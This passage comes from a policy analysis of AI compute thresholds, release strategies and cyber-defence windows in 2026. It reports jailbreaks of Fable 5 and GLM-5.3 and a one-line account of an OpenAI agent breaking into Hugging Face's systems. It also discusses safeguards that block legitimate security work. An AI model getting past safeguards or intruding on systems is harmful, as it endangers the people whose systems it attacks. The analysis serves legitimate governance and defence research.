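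Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its capabilities, and capabilities predict its risk, but each prediction is imprecise, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to a notification and an evaluation, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. Precautions such as protecting the weights can start earlier, as long as the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. EU law already uses user numbers in this way, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

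The two sides therefore disagree less about what compute can predict than about what could replace it. Hooker's index would need test results from a finished model, so a government could not use it to get early warning of a run in progress or to make a company put security in place before the weights exist. But the compute threshold also has a serious gap, because a model that stays below it never gets the evaluation that might reveal a danger. The two proposals would work better together, because compute could provide early notice of the largest runs and a yearly ranking could identify unexpectedly capable smaller models after release.

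### Reasoning at run time and distillation

A model that reasons for longer before it answers can solve harder problems, and the extra computing doesn't count as training. Hooker cites an estimate that techniques applied after the main training stage can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. By that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, a range that includes California's threshold.

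Heim and Koessler reply that larger models benefit from the same techniques, so the models trained with the most compute should remain the most capable. They also suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than it would otherwise be, as a safety margin for future techniques. Their first point is reassuring for a government that wants to watch the frontier, but it doesn't help one worried about a fixed level of capability, which smaller models can now reach.

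*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that gains from run-time compute tend to level off until researchers find ways to use more of it, so a model like GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. The paper still considers run-time compute a big challenge for training thresholds. Adding run-time compute to the total would not work well, because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model. The paper suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a second, lower one.

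Distillation weakens the link further. DistilBERT's training took about 3% of its teacher's training compute. If the same ratio held for a frontier model, a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would yield a student trained with 9 × 10²⁴, below every general threshold in the table of laws. The 3% comes from a small model of an earlier generation, so the figure today may be quite different.

Legislators can close part of this gap by choosing what to count. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU Act's preamble also includes synthetic data generation, which covers some of the work of distillation but doesn't clearly cover the teacher's own training. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training stage. In 2024 they could argue that later stages usually added about 1%, and at most 14% in nearly every case. That argument is weaker now that Z.ai has made GLM-5.3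 entirely by further training GLM-5.2's base model. Their method would assign both models the same training compute, although GLM-5.3 is much better at writing exploits.

All of these counts also rely on someone noticing the run, and training spread over many sites could make large runs harder to see.

### International caps

Some proposals would go beyond reporting and ban training above a set amount of compute worldwide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "pause thresholds" of this kind. It also suggests considering how fast the chips in a cluster can exchange data, since large training runs depend on that speed.

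This contradicts the advice not to let compute decide what may go ahead. The white paper argues that evaluations can't account for every risk of an advanced system, so a government that waits for test results may miss the danger. People who trust the tests will prefer a filter, because a cap also forbids harmless models and gives their developers no chance to prove they are harmless. There is reason to accept that drawback if a model could be dangerous during training or could hide its abilities from testers.

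A cap has to tighten over time, because a run of the permitted size produces a more capable model each year. Suppose governments believe a dangerous capability requires 10²⁷ operations and set the cap a hundred times lower, at 10²⁵. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, developers can reach the capability legally after ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.2 years. The white paper therefore recommends that regulators have the power to revise thresholds quickly, and cites the Commission's delegated acts as a model.

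Keeping the hundredfold margin would mean cutting the cap by two-thirds every year, to 1.4 × 10²² operations after six years. If the largest legal run cost $7 million at the start, it would then cost about $1,500, because the cap would be lower and chips would be cheaper. Inspectors who once had to watch a few hundred companies would have to find anyone willing to spend more than $1,500 on rented chips.

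The cap might slow this process down. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most past algorithmic progress to inventions whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, and developers under a cap could not test such inventions at larger scales or gain the larger benefits there. If the requirement fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year, the original margin would last almost ten years without any tightening of the cap.

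## Deciding how to release a model while the capability is scarce

A compute threshold lets a government learn that someone is training a large model. Once the model can do something that no other model can, its developer has to decide who may use it, and the government may want a say. The developer can keep the model internal, give vetted users access, or offer it to everyone with safeguards. It can also publish the weights, either at once or after a delay, but this is the only option it can't reverse.

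### How the expected lag changes the choice

The relevant harm is the harm that would not have happened without the release. If attackers would get an equally good model from somebody else in a month, publishing the weights today gives them the capability one month earlier, and withholding the weights protects the public for that month. A short lag therefore lowers both the harm of releasing a model and the benefit of holding it back.

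Suppose only one company has a model that can break into business networks by itself. If it published the weights, attackers would do an extra $10 million of damage a month, while defenders who have no other access to such a model would prevent $4 million a month. Publication would therefore cost the public a net $6 million a month until another developer published an equal model. The total would be $72 million if that took a year and $6 million if it took a month. If vetting users and turning away customers costs $10 million, withholding the weights is worthwhile when the wait is a year but not when it is a month.

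Because the harm adds up month by month, the calculation should use the mean lag rather than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a rival will publish in two months and a 10% chance that nobody will for three years. The median is two months, but the mean is 5.4 months, so the expected harm is almost three times what you would calculate from the median.

Developers can also underestimate the added harm of a release by comparing different kinds of access. A rival's closed model with the same capability does little to justify publishing weights, because the rival still supervises its users. Developers also make a mistake when they use one another's planned releases to justify their own. If five companies are each about to publish, each adds only a few weeks of harm, but the public might gain a year if all five held back.

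| Choice | Others will have the capability within weeks | Others will need a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model internal | Prevents little misuse, and defenders get no head start | Prevents much misuse, but only the developer benefits |
| Give it to vetted users | Helps only those who can act at once | Gives them time to repair many flaws while everyone else waits |
| Offer it with safeguards | Anyone who gets past the safeguards gains little | Anyone who gets past them gains something unavailable elsewhere |
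| Publish the weights after two weeks | Prevents a large share of the added harm | Prevents about 4% of it |
| Publish the weights at once | Adds a few weeks of misuse | Adds a year or more of misuse |

Unlike simply withholding a model, vetted access has some lasting benefit, because flaws that defenders repair stay repaired after attackers get the model. If vetted defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, they will have repaired about 15% after two weeks, 50% after two months and 88% after six. The early weeks of a head start help the most, so even a short one can be useful if the defenders are ready.

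### GPT-2 and the copy that came first

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. Over the next nine months it released the larger versions one at a time while looking for signs of misuse.

| Date in 2019 | New model available to download | Days since the announcement |
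|---|---|---|
| 14 February | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0 |
| May | GPT-2, 355 million | about 80 |
| 20 August | GPT-2, 774 million | 187 |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2, an outside copy of the full model | 189 |
| 5 November | GPT-2, 1,558 million | 264 |

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, published their OpenGPT-2 model 75 days before OpenAI released the original GPT-2 at that size. OpenAI's staged release therefore kept a model of that size from the public for about six months rather than nine.

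Money had never been much of an obstacle. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's own training run cost about $43,000, and Gokaslan and Cohen valued the cloud computing they used at about $50,000. A small firm could have paid that on the day of the announcement, so its training-cost lag was close to zero. It would only have had to collect the text and get the training to work. Anyone who estimated the cost in February could have seen that the restriction was unlikely to last long.

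In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, since OpenGPT-2 had also been available for more than two months without obvious harm. Releasing the model in stages did help OpenAI learn. Each version was only two to three times as large as the one before, so the way people used one gave some idea of what to expect from the next.

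### Mythos Preview: vetted users first, then safeguards

The releases of 2026 involved a capability with much clearer potential for harm, and the developers had less time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for vetted organisations only | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users | 63 |
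| 12 June | The US Commerce Department restricts both, and Anthropic suspends them | 66 |
| 16 June | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 weights are available | 70 |
| 26 June | The US government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again | 80 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 85 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands vetted access to three tiers | 182 |

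In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. The company argued that defenders needed to start immediately because such capabilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely. A company that wanted to publish its model could have cited the same short lag to argue that withholding it was pointless.

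The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction from outside Anthropic in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention, but considered extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic's tests suggested a large jump in capability. The earlier Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. If no public model came close, releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards in April would have added a lot of harm.

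OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, which greatly reduced Anthropic's lead. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so its release did not make Mythos Preview's weights safe to publish.

In June Anthropic separated the capability from the rest of the model by making two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, attributed the change to greater confidence in the new safeguards, as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Nolan also notes that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, so commercial reasons may have played a part.

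When someone asks Fable 5 for help with a risky task in cybersecurity or biology, smaller AI systems called classifiers block the request, and in most cases the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's early data showed that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Most users could therefore use the new model's other abilities without waiting for the cyber capability to become common.

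The classifiers also stop legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still won't reach the dangerous abilities. Security teams outside the vetted group have to put up with these refusals for a time that depends on the lag. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, attackers can use it instead, so the refusals do little to stop them while still inconveniencing defenders.

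### The Commerce Department's order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US export control directive ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

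Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reports.

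The dispute was largely about whether the jailbreak let attackers do more harm than they already could. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained almost nothing from this jailbreak.

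Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report can repeat the comparison. It is harder to tell what else a user might have got out of Fable 5. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government had some reason to check whether the reported method led to anything worse, and a pause was at least possible because the model was closed.

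The order was a poor way to make that check. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the ban also covered allied governments and Anthropic's own staff. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser in the same administration, who found it absurd to allow exports of advanced AI chips to China but deny Britons the best American models. The security researcher Peter Girnus recalled that attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s had generally failed. That comparison fits published weights better than a closed model, which its developer could switch off within hours.

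After talks with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company has started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it.

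The first criterion measures added harm, so a jailbreak's score should fall as the capability spreads. A method that fully unlocked Mythos 5 in June would have given attackers a capability they couldn't download anywhere. Since November they have been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs comparably in AISI's tests. A regulator using the scale would need to update its list of existing tools every few weeks.

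### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: publishing after a pause

Z.ai used the American order to promote GLM-5.2. According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), it timed the model's opening for 5:21, the minute Anthropic had received the directive. The weights were not yet out when that article appeared on 14 June. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) reports that people could download them two days later under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

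Publishing GLM-5.2 probably added much less harm than publishing Mythos 5 would have. AISI found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. But both comparisons are with closed models. GLM-5.2's safeguards were weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks that could have harmful uses. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test.

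Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It trained the model to find software flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them rose more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it gave selected security partners early access and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks of testing and strengthening. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

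The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* that Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on the evening of 28 August, 14 days after the announcement. The next open-weight model with at least the same cyber ability was probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November. If so, GLM-5.3 gave attackers such a model two to three months sooner. Without the 14-day pause, they would have had it two weeks earlier still, so the pause cut the time they gained by 13% to 18%.

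Testing is worth more than those two weeks if it can change the decision. A developer that finds something alarming while the model is still closed can cancel the release. Z.ai had announced the publication date and kept to it, which suggests that it expected the tests to lead to improvements rather than a cancellation. The improvements included screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only the copies that Z.ai or another careful host runs, and a user with the weights can train the refusals away.

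Z.ai also promised that only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. This is easy to enforce on its own service but not on other people's computers, and the company acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modify or use the published model. The licence adds one safety condition, which requires organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service. This may lead the largest cloud companies to supervise their customers, but it doesn't affect a criminal group that runs its own copy.

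### Do small defenders need the weights?

Z.ai argued that publishing its model would help defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Volunteers and small companies maintain much of the software everyone uses, and Anthropic's first list of partners could include only a few of them. Restricting release protects those who get early access but leaves the others waiting, and attackers may prefer to target the ones who are still unprotected.

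A recent attack gives this argument some support. An OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American frontier models blocked their requests. On 12 June, foreign defenders saw that one government letter could end their access overnight, which gave them another reason to want their own copies.

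Price matters too. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3. At launch, Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, seven to eleven times as much, even for those Anthropic approved.

Small defenders may not need the weights themselves. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 GB at 8 bits each. An eight-chip H100 server has only 640 GB of memory, so running the model at that precision takes two servers and costs about $48 an hour. Most small teams would use a hosted copy, which a developer could offer without publishing the weights. For these teams, cheap accounts with fewer refusals would be nearly as useful as the weights. The case for releasing weights is strongest for teams that can't send confidential code to an outside company or can't rely on continued access.

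Opponents of publication think attackers will make better use of the model than defenders will. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after GLM-5.3's announcement that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing closed model, and Z.ai also had commercial reasons for its position, so neither company's view should carry much weight without evidence of how attackers and defenders use the released model.

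The disagreement is partly about which defenders matter. A powerful model helps a large software maker repair flaws in its own software, but a hospital still has to wait for the repair and install it. When a capability mostly threatens organisations like the hospital, giving software makers early access is more valuable than giving everyone access at the same time. Early access helps with flaws in a small open-source project only if the project's maintainers also receive it.

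Anthropic has gradually widened its list. On 6 October it opened an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access that block fewer of their requests. That was six months after Project Glasswing began and 39 days after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. Vetting would have protected more defenders if Anthropic had opened the expanded programme while the capability was still scarce.

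### A review that leaves out open weights

The US government has tried to take part in these decisions through voluntary review. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release. Anthropic has since promised that before it broadly releases any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will let designated agencies test the model and its safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for government tests.

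The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open-weight ones. Open-weight models need review before release more, because officials who miss a danger cannot correct the mistake once the weights are published. With a closed model, the developer can still add a classifier or suspend access, as Anthropic did in June.

The omission is understandable on practical grounds. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, and an American agency can't force them to submit to a review. Blocking downloads would also be difficult. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines Washington declining to ban a Chinese model because people could keep sharing the file. A review could still cover American open-weight developers and American companies that host foreign models. In August, Axios reported that the administration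 appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

The reviews may also not be voluntary in practice. ChinaTalk calls the American system "de facto involuntary", and after the June order a company has good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. When a review ends in an unexplained order, it is hard for any developer to know which safeguards would be enough.

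### Models that never come out

A developer that keeps its strongest model internal avoids jailbreaks and copied weights, as long as nobody steals the model. It can still use the model for its own research. This may be the best choice for a very dangerous capability with a long expected lag. If others are only a few months behind, keeping the model internal wastes time that defenders could have used to prepare.

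Restricting access also leaves outsiders guessing about what AI can do. Several of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement on 7 April, and the public first heard of the model through a data leak in March. AISI has noted that Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos says that Chinese developers may well have much better models in private too. The article also quotes an anonymous security researcher who studies frontier models to anticipate attacks and fears that restrictions will make this harder.

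In July, four ChinaTalk writers discussed whether China would allow the release of a Mythos-level model. They considered an open release, access for ministries and selected companies first, and a secret model that only the government and the model's developer would use. Three gave the secret model a 10–20% chance, but the fourth considered it the most likely outcome, at 45%. That writer argued that a model is easier to hide than a factory, because satellite images of a data centre don't show which chips it contains or what they are doing. Officials who control access may also delay a release by testing indefinitely, since nobody wants the blame for approving one that goes wrong.

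GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out openly after all, but a secret model could exist alongside them. Their release therefore shows outsiders only the minimum that Chinese developers can do.

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model can miss models kept for internal use. Anthropic's promise of early government access refers to tests before a broad release, so it is unclear whether the agencies would see a model the company never meant to release. California goes further by requiring large developers to give the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but the public still learns little about how capable those models are.

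Secrecy also distorts estimates of the lag, even more than a late release does. If a company finishes a model in February and tells nobody, and a rival publishes the weights of an equal model in August, the lag appears to be zero. Outsiders would conclude that there is no time to prepare for new capabilities, when defenders could have had six months.

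## Using the time before a capability spreads

Withholding a dangerous model usually delays the spread of its capabilities rather than preventing it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed treating this delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

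As a fixed capability gets cheaper, restrictions on it have to cover more people every year. Toner illustrates this by imagining a world where making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with the enrichment plants but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Others are more hostile to restrictions. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticises Washington and industry for spending heavily on restricting access and too little on long-term defences. Toner accepts some restriction, because a later release lengthens the buffer.

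Good forecasts also lengthen the buffer, since preparation can start before the capability exists. In cybersecurity, the capability arrived earlier than forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview's cyber ability was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Anyone who planned by the trend would have expected such a model in about November 2026, when people could already download GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview.

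*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) had also called for adaptation to complement limits on what models can do. It distinguishes between avoiding, defending against and remedying harm. In cybersecurity, avoiding means making an attack less likely, for example by having hosting companies check their customers. Defending means making the attack fail, usually by repairing the flaw it relies on. Remedying means limiting the damage afterwards, for example by restoring a hospital's records from a backup.

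A hospital can test its backups without knowing how an attacker will get in, so it can prepare remedies without access to any special model. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it, so the length of the window matters most for defence.

### When is a window long enough?

Defenders are ready in time only if

window > time to find a flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix

The window for Mythos Preview was 143 days, from its announcement on 7 April to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that the model had found. By convention, finders publish the details about 45 days after a fix so that users have time to install it. Fixing and installing therefore take about 59 days, so maintainers had to hear about a flaw by about 30 June for users to be protected before the weights came out.

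Some maintainers need much longer. The same convention allows up to 90 days before a finder discloses an unfixed flaw. A maintainer who used all 90, followed by 45 days for installation, would have needed the report by 15 April, eight days after the announcement.

The two-week average probably understates how long fixes take, because it presumably covers only flaws already fixed, and the difficult ones take longest. Installation times vary even more. A browser can update itself within days, while a factory or hospital may keep old software running for years because it can't easily stop the equipment. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase within months.

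### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May, the roughly 50 partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

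These companies could repair their own code. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and repairs there went much more slowly.

| Progress by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged | 6,202 |
| People checked | 1,752 |
| People confirmed as real and that severe | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 530 |
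| Maintainers fixed | 75 |

The reported flaws include 175 that nobody had checked first, because some maintainers asked to receive findings directly. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the flaws Anthropic reported and about 1% of those the model flagged. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives 97 confirmed fixes out of 1,596 reports to 281 projects. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

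The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about data showing that almost nothing had been patched, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since details of an unpatched flaw help attackers. It also pointed out that most reports were less than 90 days old and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But outsiders can't check how much of the work was useful.

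These counts are from 98 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so many more fixes must have followed. If maintainers met the 90-day limit, they had fixed all 530 reported flaws by 20 August, but users had only eight days to install the last fixes before the release.

Anthropic expected about 3,900 of the flagged open-source flaws to turn out to be real and serious. If it began reporting them on 7 April and kept up the same pace, it had told maintainers of about 990 by 30 June, the last date that left 59 days to write and install fixes. By this rough estimate, users were protected against about a quarter of the flaws by the time attackers could download GLM-5.3. Anthropic may have reported faster over the summer, which would raise that share, but many fixes probably took more than two weeks, which would lower it.

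It is also unclear how many of the findings required Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, partly because of the free use Anthropic had promised, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a code library that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

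### Who could start, and when

The 143 days applied only to the first partners. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Group | Access to a Mythos model | Head start before GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 first partners | 7 April or earlier | At least 143 days |
| About 150 further organisations | From 2 June | Up to 87 days |
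| Customers of Anthropic's security product | 21 August | 7 days |
| Everyone else | None | None |

The project included about 200 organisations, leaving out almost every hospital, local government and small software company. Those left out benefited when a partner repaired software they used, but they could not use the same model to search their own systems for flaws. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe complained that defenders went without Mythos while open-weight models spread. Saxe expected criminals with private copies of these models to manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in.

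Those left out could still use generally available models. Business customers used one of these, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code within three weeks. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes much the same case for open models as Z.ai did. For most organisations, GLM-5.3 was indeed the first model of its kind they could use without anyone's approval, but attackers could start searching with it at the same time.

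### From a public fix to a working attack

A fix protects only people who have installed it, and it can show attackers where the flaw is in systems that haven't been updated. Open-source developers often publish repaired code before they ship it to users. Security researchers call the time in between the patch gap. In the past, few attackers could exploit this gap, because working backwards from a fix to the flaw took time and expertise.

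*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The model produced working exploits for all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. The exploits could have let an attacker steal files from the computer of someone who merely visited a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Neither Z.ai nor any other company providing the model refused the requests.

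The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. Spread over six versions, that is about $17,000 each, which a criminal group could afford more easily than a teenager.

The team spent about as much on Google's Chrome and never succeeded, though better instructions or a stronger model might change that. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it, so later attempts should be harder. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) adds that an attacker who has found an exploit still has to get people to visit the page.

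Even with these limits, the result makes the usual 45 days for installing updates look far too long. If attackers can turn a fix into an exploit within two days, users need the update within two days of the fix becoming public. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, so if fixes enter the public code at random times and go out with the next update, five in seven will wait more than two days. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

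Some attackers already move that fast, with or without AI. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September criminals began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform on which companies store and build software, one day after it was disclosed. Defenders therefore face another short race against attackers with every new fix, even after a capability has spread.

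### The disclosures of October 2026

In the second half of October, so many serious flaws became public within about a week that people began to speak of "Black October". Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, let attackers execute their own code on a server. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10 and reports that the developers had to schedule emergency fixes after a leak. GitLab fixed another flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10 and affected versions going back 12 years (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026).

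An attacker tried to use the GitLab flaw against Alpine Linux, a widely used operating system project. Its team rebuilt the server and then discovered that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because the vulnerable part was in the separate Ruby software underneath (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026). An administrator who had installed only the GitLab update could still have been exposed.

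In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, the software developer Drew Silcock (2026) lists several more cases from the same week, including problems at the hosting company Railway and the AI tool LiteLLM. In one case, someone had posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat.

Lambert calls this the moment when the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize". That may be right, but the evidence is circumstantial. A new and more thorough search would be expected to find a flaw that survived 12 years of human review, but people were finding very old flaws long before AI could help. Human mistakes turned the PHP and Linux flaws into emergencies, though people who handle more flaws also have more chances to leak one.

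If AI did find many of these flaws, defenders may have been the ones using it. A flaw reported in mid-July would reach its 90-day limit in mid-October. Z.ai had not yet announced GLM-5.3 in mid-July, so nobody outside the company and its selected partners could have used that model to find the flaw. The October wave could therefore be the delayed result of the defensive searches that began in spring.

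A count of disclosures also measures what people found and reported, not what attackers used. AI probably contributed to the number of disclosures, but showing that it caused the wave would require the finders to say which tools they used. Blaming open-weight models in particular would require evidence from the attacks themselves.

### Would an open release in April have been a disaster?

Anthropic maintains that Project Glasswing gave defenders a valuable head start and that the spread of models like GLM-5.3 has raised the risk. In the company's tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with safeguards. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) cites 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge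 that defenders can also benefit from GLM-5.3.

Lambert has long defended open-weight models, but in April he conceded in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects, that the cyber danger was far more tangible than earlier fears about GPT-4. On 6 October he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Security incidents would clearly have increased, but this would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a step change in risk. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it.

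On 30 October, after that month's disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" had needed a definition and that it understated the expense and turbulence for anyone who hadn't expected them. Lambert also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe.

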